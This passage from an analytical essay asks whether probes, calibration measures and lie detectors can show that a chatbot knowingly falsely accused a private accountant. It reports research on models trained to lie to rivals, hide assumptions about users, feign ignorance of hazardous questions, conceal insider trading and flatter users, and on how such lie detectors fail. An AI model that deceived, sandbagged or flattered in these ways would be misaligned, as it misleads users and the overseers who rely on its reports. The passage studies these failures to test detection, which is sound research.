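Other studies support Sarfati and colleagues' finding that a model's activations are a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared signals from a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, on the same 1,000 trivia questions. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly but stated maximum confidence on 98% of the 1,000, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701. Probes of its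 activations had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on which activations Cacioli used.

Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement across ten runs. But the agreement score appears to count how many of the ten runs were correct, which nobody can compute without already knowing the answer. The 0.999 does not show that an investigator could recognise a false accusation almost perfectly by repeating the question.

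In an exploratory experiment, Cacioli trained the model to state a confidence that matched how often it had been right across ten runs. Its stated confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with the AUROC rising to 0.774. But the model now stated almost only 5% or 95%, and these figures were far too extreme to take literally. Of the answers at 95%, 77% were right, and of those at 5%, 22% were right.

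Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined why a model's stated confidence is less informative than its activations. They worked with three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that were right. They trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In one model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

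The researchers trained another probe to predict the confidence that the model would state. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers compared the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04, so the direction that best predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that best predicted stated confidence. When a model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

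The researchers then changed the models' stated confidence by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. They built the pattern by subtracting the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence. Adding the pattern raised one model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. They next used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each problem and steered its stated confidence toward that estimate.

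| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% |

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information they need but do not use it when they state a confidence. The results support this for mathematics problems, but "information" here means something a trained probe can extract. The probe learned to predict success from answers that researchers had marked, so the improvement drew on knowledge from outside the model. A steered model states roughly what the probe computed, and a company could display the probe's number instead. A court would have no reason to treat the steered figure as a more sincere report by the model.

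The probe also predicts whether a model will solve a problem it has not yet answered, but the accountant needs to know about a particular sentence the chatbot has already written. To build a similar probe for criminal records, researchers would need many records they had already verified.

### Calibrated overall, overconfident about private people

Even a well-calibrated confidence signal can be wrong in the cases that lead to defamation claims. For example, if a chatbot makes 100 statements with 90% confidence in each, and 90 are true, its confidence is well calibrated, but the other 10 statements are false.

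| Subject (invented test) | Statements | True | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 20 | 12 | 60% | 90% |
| Everything else | 80 | 78 | 97.5% | 90% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |

The ECE is zero because two errors cancel out. The chatbot is overconfident by 30 percentage points about private individuals and slightly underconfident about everything else. Eight of its ten false statements are about private individuals. A company could truthfully advertise that its model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, even though the figure is 60% for statements about private individuals like the accountant.

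Real models are also better calibrated on some subjects than others. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the wording of books, but slightly underconfident about unknowable facts. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. When trained only on trivia, the model made predictions with an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task, where it gave almost everything a low score. Any model's confidence is probably less reliable on questions about private people, who rarely appear in training text.

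The company could relabel the 20 statements as 60% confident. That would be an improvement, but someone would have to decide which group each statement belongs to. The accountant is a private individual, a member of a profession and the subject of a criminal accusation. Suppose five of the 20 statements accuse someone of a crime and only one of those is true. Then 90% of all the chatbot's statements are true, compared with 60% of its statements about private people and 20% of its accusations against them. All three figures are correct, and each describes a group that includes the statement about her.

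The narrowest group seems the most relevant but has the least data. With 12 true statements out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying accuracy runs from about 36% to 81%. With one out of five, it runs from about 1% to 72%, which rules out very little. The company would need about 1,000 verified statements of that kind to estimate a rate near 60% to within three percentage points. Checking them would be slow because someone would have to search court records for people with common names.

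Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports or model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Even after the relabelling, the true and false statements about private people would all have the same 60% confidence. To judge the sentence about the accountant, we would need a signal that separates true statements about private people from false ones. A high AUROC for the whole test does not show that a signal can do this, because the signal could reach it by scoring statements about geography high and statements about people low. Researchers would have to compute the AUROC for statements about private people alone.

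### Which reading would count?

The investigator has a token probability of 0.62, a stated confidence of 95%, agreement in 4 of 10 runs and a truth-probe score of 0.30. Their average is 0.57, but there is no reason to weight them equally or to assume that a probe score of 0.30 means a 30% chance that the statement is true.

The disagreement does not by itself show that any of the readings is faulty. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two open models translate English into five languages and compared token-level signals with the confidence the models stated for individual words. The two kinds of signal were about equally good at finding translation errors, though neither was very good, and they had little or no correlation with each other. Two readings can therefore be similarly useful on average and still conflict about a particular word.

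The investigator also cannot just pick the kind of reading that seems most reliable. Agreement in 4 of 10 runs measures how often the chatbot repeats the accusation, so a model that had learned a false rumour could repeat it in all 10. Probes did well in Cacioli's comparison, but that comparison used trivia questions.

A test could settle which reading deserves the most weight. The company would collect about 1,000 statements that the same chatbot had made about private people under the same settings, check whether each was true, and take all four readings for each. It would then see which reading or combination best separated the true statements from the false ones. It could also look up the statements with readings like the accountant's. If 15% of those were true, 15% would be the most defensible confidence in the accusation, even though none of the four readings is 15%.

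That 15% would be the company's estimate, based on its records of the chatbot's past performance. The company would also have to choose the method before any dispute began. Otherwise each side could cite a different genuine measurement, with the company's lawyers citing the 95% and the accountant's lawyers citing the 0.30.

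## Can a probe read what a model takes to be true?

The accountant's lawyers would offer the truth-probe score of 0.30 as a sign that the chatbot represented its accusation as false. How good a sign it is depends on how researchers built the probe.

### How researchers build a probe

Researchers might begin with several hundred statements about cities, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false ("The city of Paris is in Australia"). They record the model's activations for each statement at one layer, one of the successive stages in which the model processes text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with a Llama model that has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Most researchers use the activations for the last token, because the activations for earlier tokens cannot reflect the words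 that come after them.

They then fit one weight for each activation. If $h$ is the list of activations for a statement, $\mu$ the average list over all the training statements and $w$ the list of weights, the probe's score is

$$p=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot(h-\mu)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. Suppose a model had two activations instead of 4,096, and $w$ were $(2,-1)$. A statement with $h-\mu=(0.5,\,0.2)$ gives $z=0.8$ and a score of 0.69. One with $(-0.3,\,0.25)$ gives $z=-0.85$ and a score of 0.30. A statement scores higher the further it lies along the direction of $w$. A simpler method finds a direction without fitting, by subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones.

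Finally, the researchers test the probe on a subject left out of its training data. If a probe trained on cities also works on chemical elements, it can't be relying on place names. Azaria and Mitchell ran this test in 2023 with 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained a small neural network on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, using activations from five layers of each of two models.

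Burns, Ye and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They answered each question both "Yes" and "No" to get two opposite statements, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and looked for a direction along which the two scores behaved like the probabilities of a claim and its negation. For each pair, the probe incurs the penalty

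$$\bigl(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\bigr)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is large when the two scores don't add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. It penalizes scores of 0.6 and 0.4 by 0.16, but scores of 0.99 and 0.01 by only 0.0001, so the method pushes scores toward 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. Accuracy was often above 80%, but it was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model tested that has the architecture today's chatbots use.

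Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements that their models were very likely to understand. In plots of the larger models' activations, the true statements visibly separated from the false ones. Probes trained on one kind of statement also worked on other kinds.

A probe might pick out probable text instead of true text, and negated statements help test for this. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability a large Llama model assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. A probe that separates true from false statements in both sets must therefore reflect something other than probability.

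### The trouble with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both earlier methods on a larger model, the 60-layer LLaMA 30b. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well on unfamiliar subjects. They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and swapped the labels to match. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about 50% right.

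| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other subjects | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Other subjects | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All subjects, plus negated company statements | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Other subjects | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Other subjects | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
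| Negated companies | All subjects, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

A probe that didn't respond to the word "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, because it would classify each one the same way as the original statement. The probes got 37% to 41% right, which suggests that they responded only partly to the word. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set brought accuracy only slightly above chance.

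The method without labels did no better, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. These scores add up to about 1 and are far from 0.5, so both parts of the penalty are close to zero. The probe had learned which sentences contained a negation. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but the adjustment failed here, and Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better one might work.

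Their deeper objection would apply even to a probe that handled "not" correctly. The statements that researchers can label with certainty are mostly uncontroversial facts from reference works, and many other properties coincide with truth in those statements. A probe could be detecting sentences that are true and commonly believed, true and easy to verify online, or true and socially acceptable to assert. Such a probe would score just as well as one that detected truth alone, and researchers can't remove every such coincidence without including statements whose labels are in doubt.

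Logical consistency doesn't solve this. For any property $P$ of a statement $x$,

$$\Pr(x\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)=1.$$

A statement is either both true and commonly believed, or it fails at least one of those conditions, so the probabilities of the two cases add up to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for truth.

### What later tests changed

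Poulis and colleagues found that the problem with negation depends heavily on the layer. They trained a probe on plain statements about cities and applied it to negated ones. At layers 4 to 10 of their 32-layer model, it ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers it ranked them well. The model seems to represent a statement's wording in earlier layers and its truth in later ones. The choice of layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers near the end of their model. They also used messier statements, and their probes were neural networks, which can fit accidental features of the training data more easily than a single direction can.

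The probes had other weaknesses. Poulis and colleagues gave the model statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The direction that separated true from false statements also changed with the prompt. For simple facts, the direction for bare statements was almost perpendicular, at many layers, to the direction for the same statements after "Is the following correct?" A probe trained on bare sentences may therefore use the wrong direction when applied to a chatbot's reply.

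Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested probes against Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what they did, which satisfies the condition of use. Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. These are the most favourable recent results, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts. For the accountant, moderate coherence is a serious weakness, because a defence expert would ask what score the probe gives to the negation, "A court did not convict her of fraud in 2019."

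*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. It used definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical judgments and facts within stories, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model takes an event to have really happened, since statements that are true only within a story score high too.

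The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked again after the user had claimed expertise and endorsed a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. But a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have revised its estimate, in which case there was no lie for the probe to detect. *Not One Belief* (2026) offers some evidence that this happens. It followed a truth probe through conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that after the user spoke again, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept.

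In the other kind, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected falsehoods, so true statements counted as the lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank these statements backwards and have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked what the prompt called for would have an AUROC near 1. The result of about 0.55 fits neither. When the researchers trained a probe on the expectation-inverted statements and tested it on the five ordinary kinds, its AUROC was 0.28, which is worse than guessing.

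A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one, so a general direction exists. But training on encyclopaedia facts alone doesn't reveal it, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

### True, widely said, or about to be asserted?

A high probe score could mean that the model takes a statement to be true, that the statement resembles things many people say, or that the model is about to assert it. In ordinary conversation, all three usually hold together. The table shows the score to expect under each reading when they don't.

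| Case | If the probe tracks truth | If it tracks what people widely say | If it tracks what the model will assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The earth orbits the sun", in an ordinary answer | High | High | High |
| "People use only 10% of their brains", as the model is about to correct it | Low | High | Low |
| "The sun orbits the earth", as the model plays Aristotle | Low | Low | High |
| A private fact that the model is about to deny | High | No clear prediction | Low |

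Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the case in the last row with a simple game. The prompt told the model whether an access flag was 0 or 1, and a user who was either an ally or a rival asked for the value. Training rewarded one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and afterward it gave every rival in the test the false answer. Jayabahu trained a probe only on conversations with allies to detect the true value from the activations just before the model answered. At the last layer, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the true values almost perfectly in reverse.

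With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. With rivals they are opposites, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which in this model was also the answer it was about to give. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. A probe that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected the true value with an AUROC of 1.000.

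The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have detected a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value from a comparison. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation also reached 1.000 there, but only in deeper layers, and the models in that version deceived rivals less consistently.

A probe trained on a chatbot's ordinary, accurate answers may learn to detect what the chatbot asserts instead of what is true, because the two are the same in those answers. Testing the probe on more answers of this kind can't reveal the mistake. Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every ally conversation correctly in one version of the game. With rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Opposing experts in a lawsuit could each present a probe with a flawless test record and still disagree completely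 about the disputed answer.

Role-play separates what a model asserts from both other readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They collected false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and rescaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. The trained model identified itself as the character in 98% of checks, but the scores for these claims rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by the claims 14% of the time. The probe was evidently not tracking what the character would assert.

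This result seems to conflict with Jayabahu's, perhaps because the two studies read activations at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a complete statement. Jayabahu read them just before the model answered, and at the last layer those activations directly determine the next word. At earlier layers, even the probes trained only on allies could detect the true value.

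The evidence on whether probes track what people widely say is weaker. After the role-play training, claims from each character's era averaged 0.43, which implies that they averaged about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods at 0. We would expect this if the probe responded partly to how many people have held a claim, but also if outdated science were harder for the model to judge than the location of Paris. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

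A theory of how truth directions arise gives another reason for caution. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict the text that followed. If large models learn the distinction in this way, their truth direction may partly reflect what kind of source a sentence seems to come from, and even a true accusation of fraud reads differently from an encyclopaedia entry.

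### Changing the activations

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices using advice from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster reverses everything the uncle says and does very well, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle buys different shares. A probe can likewise extract accurate information from a model's activations even if the model uses that information in some other way or not at all. To test whether and how the model uses it, researchers change the activations and observe what the model then writes.

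Marks and Tegmark gave a model example statements marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence made the model favour "TRUE", even though the text still said Chicago. This is much better evidence than a high AUROC, because it shows that the activations affected the model's answer.

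Even so, pushing activations along a direction might make many words more likely, whether or not they are correct. To control for this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, stopped sentences just before the word that would make them true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activations in each direction. They compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. Their own probe's direction had a standardised effect of 0.439 on the correct ending beyond its effect on the random one. The direction found by subtracting averages had the weakest effect of the four they tested, 0.155, although Marks and Tegmark had found that this kind of direction influenced their models more than directions from other methods did.

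Other interventions show that a direction can be good for detecting truth but poor for changing behaviour. In Jayabahu's game, one direction detected the true value perfectly, but pushing the Gemma model along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one subject slightly increased a model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. A probe for the accountant's case would need to rely on the general direction, because researchers have few verified examples from her subject. But there is weaker evidence that the model uses that direction.

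The intervention most relevant to a false accusation may be one on retraction. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models tend to withdraw answers that a probe scores as incorrect and keep those it scores as correct, even when the scores don't match the facts. Steering the activations changed whether models retracted. The signal the probe reads follows the model's own errors and affects what the model does next, as a belief would.

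### What the 0.30 would show

The chatbot asserted that a court had convicted the accountant, so a probe that merely tracked the chatbot's assertions should have given the sentence a high score. The score of 0.30 is therefore some evidence against that reading, but it is consistent with several others. Hardly anyone has said that this accountant committed fraud, and accusing a named person of a crime is less socially acceptable than saying where Paris is. A probe that tracked how common or how socially acceptable a statement is would give the accusation a low score even if it were true.

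The model may also have no information about an obscure accountant, and a probe trained only on true and false statements can't show this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models on sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Standard probes often confidently classified these as true or false. Even a score of 0.5 would be ambiguous, because the model might be uncertain or the probe might be bad at telling such statements apart. The researchers also trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined them, which worked better and carried over better to new subjects. For the accountant, a "neither" result would probably be the most informative.

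The investigator could learn more by scoring some related sentences. The numbers below are invented, and in both columns the accusation scores 0.30.

| Sentence | Scores if the model has no information about her | Scores if it represents the accusation as false |
|---|---|---|
| "A court convicted her of fraud in 2019" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "A court did not convict her of fraud in 2019" | 0.33 | 0.72 |
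| The accusation with a made-up name | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Real convictions of other little-known people (average) | 0.31 | 0.78 |

In the middle column, the probe gives every statement of this kind about 0.30, including the negation and the true accusations, so we can't learn anything about the accountant from the score. In the right-hand column, the probe distinguishes the accountant from a made-up person, and this accusation from true ones. Only that pattern would support her lawyers. They would also need to rule out more specific explanations. For example, the model might represent the conviction as real but the year as wrong, which would also make the whole sentence false.

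A score above 0.5 would not have cleared the chatbot either. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, includes a test of one truth probe in 15 models. Its AUROC on simple statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe typically found only half of the statements it should have flagged. If a company used a probe with those rates to check 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, it would catch 25 of the false ones and wrongly flag about 10 true ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the typical detection rate was 76%, so the company would catch 38 false statements and wrongly flag about 48 true ones.

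The timing of the reading also matters, because the investigator took the score from the finished sentence. When the chatbot chose the word "convicted", it had not yet written "of fraud in 2019", so the probe had no complete accusation to score. The model might have represented the accusation as false only after the sentence was complete, much as a person can blurt something out and immediately realise it is wrong. To show that the chatbot said something it already represented as false, the lawyers would need evidence from before it wrote the sentence.

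## Can anyone tell when a model says what it does not believe?

With evidence of that kind, the accountant's lawyers could argue that the accusation was a knowing falsehood, meaning that the chatbot believed the accusation was false when it wrote it. In an honest error, a model writes something false without internally representing it as false. Lie detectors are meant to distinguish the two. Many are probes, like the one that produced the 0.30, but researchers usually train them on honest and dishonest answers instead of bare statements about cities. Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

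The court in *Derry v Peek* drew the same distinction between dishonesty and carelessness, and cleared the tramway directors of fraud because they honestly believed what they had said. A reliable lie detector would help show whether a speaker had the honesty that good faith requires, since it would detect when he didn't believe what he said, but it would reveal very little about whether he had been careless.

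Many fabricated claims may not be lies. A model could invent the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, or describe Michael Batkin as a chess player in Anthropic's example, without believing something else. If most false accusations arise this way, even a perfect lie detector would miss most of them. The company could truthfully report that its chatbot had not lied about the accountant, but that would not help her show whether the company had taken reasonable care.

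### Deciding what a model believes

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies, so they have to establish what the model believed. In *Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement. The conversation may contain clear support for the statement. The model may assert the statement by default and contradict it only when researchers add pressure or an incentive. Or the model may have done well on training text that it could predict only if it had learned the fact. The table applies these criteria to the accountant.

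| Evidence of belief | When the accusation would be a knowing falsehood | What happened in her case |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The chatbot has just searched the court records and found no convictions | It had little more than her name |
| Answers without pressure | The chatbot accuses her when the client demands a scandal, but otherwise almost always reports a clean record | The client applied no pressure, and four of ten runs accused her |
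| Training | The model learned from its training text that she has a clean record | She barely appeared in the text |

None of the criteria shows that the chatbot believed she was innocent. If a lie detector flagged the accusation, researchers would have no independent way to check whether the detector was right.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood contextual if a reader can identify it from the conversation alone, as in the court search example. The others are introspective, and the same words can be a lie from one model and sincere from another. Under the definition, a knowing falsehood can even be true. If the court search had missed a real conviction, the chatbot's accusation against the accountant would have been true even though the chatbot believed it was false.

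Detecting introspective falsehoods is circular, because finding out what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) warns that tests may therefore include only lies that are relatively easy to detect. Researchers often produce introspective lies by training a model to behave in some way and deny it. But a model that has learned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were denying.

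They tried to do better with models that secretly assume the user is a woman, or a man. In one test, the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model trained to assume that the user was a woman chose the feminine "allée", but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The better of their two sets of models showed the hidden assumption in 78% of such indirect tests. An earlier model from another group, which was supposed to assume a female user, still assumed a male one 23% of the time. An investigator could similarly ask the accountant's chatbot to complete a licence application for her and check how it answers the question about criminal convictions.

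Honest mistakes can also get into a collection of lies. For *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to lie and kept the instructions that led it to stand by its lies more than 80% of the time. They wanted it to imitate a liar rather than someone who had made an honest mistake, but people who are sincerely mistaken often stand by what they said too. Cooney and colleagues examined a set of questions about hazardous science that other researchers had used to elicit lies, and found that roughly a third of the official answers may be wrong or ambiguous. A model that contradicts one of those answers may therefore be telling the truth.

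### A promising probe and a harder benchmark

Many later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supplied the same statement as its answer in both cases. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement, which left text such as "The blue whale is the". Because that text is not yet true or false, the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. The probe also did well in situations unlike its training data, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading.

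Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake affected only the threshold, so the probe still ranked the answers as well as before, but labeling a particular answer a lie requires a threshold.

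The benchmark Liars' Bench, also from 2025, was a harder test. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type were close to chance on most datasets when the threshold flagged 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question that it has been able to answer elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually gave the honest answers higher lie scores than the lies.

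A rule that flags every "I don't know" does far better on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.916, because nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge and few of the honest answers are. To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly.

They tried to distinguish the lies from the honest replies using what they call a knowledge direction. To compute it, they wrote the same denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, then subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. On the identical replies, the direction had an AUROC of 0.793. Only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so it was detecting something, but that may have been a difference between the questions, since the lies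 and honest replies answered different ones. The direction did better on Mistral (0.840), barely beat the random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

A direction of this kind may be more relevant to the accountant's case than an ordinary lie detector, because her criminal record is, for the chatbot, close to a question that nobody can answer. If the chatbot flatly accused her while its activations showed that it had no information, it would resemble Lord Herschell's speaker, who is conscious of not knowing whether a statement is true and therefore has no honest belief in it. But Al Zami and colleagues tested the direction on models that denied having knowledge, whereas the accountant's chatbot claimed knowledge it lacked. A model can also lack information without representing that fact, in which case the comparison with Lord Herschell's speaker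 fails.

### Different lies and assumed characters

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether better training instructions could produce one probe that catches every kind of lie. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, and the choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies.

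Across ten datasets, the probe based on the original instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best specialised probe for each dataset, but they picked it after seeing the results. In a separate test where they knew the kind of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of lie to look for would have to run several probes, and each one added could raise more false alarms.

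Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may treat an honest answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. In one example, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

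von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined this problem with 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie.

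Most of the earlier probes they tested seemed to work when the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed the ordinary prompt, but a probe could succeed there just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

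| What the researchers trained the probe on | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | False answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements placed in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
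| Statements, plus orders to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes apparently treated obedience as a sign of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues largely solved this by adding examples in which the model was told to give false answers. But they designed their probe around the problems they had identified, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. On Gemma 4, the probe that used "did you lie?" passed all three of their tests for misleading cues but still had an AUROC of 0.171 with the character's prompt, which suggests they haven't found all the misleading cues.

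Their definition also counts more statements as lies than a court would. If a user asks the model to play a flat-earther and it says the earth is flat, the statement counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's default belief, even though the user may know the model is acting. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can harm users whatever the model's reason for stating it. But even if a detector correctly identified a lie in this sense, that would not show that the model acted in bad faith.

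### One denial, true from one model and false from another

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. Three detectors, based on activations or token probabilities, had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told ordinary models to lie. On the trained liars, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Another model that read the liars' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test included only lies in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

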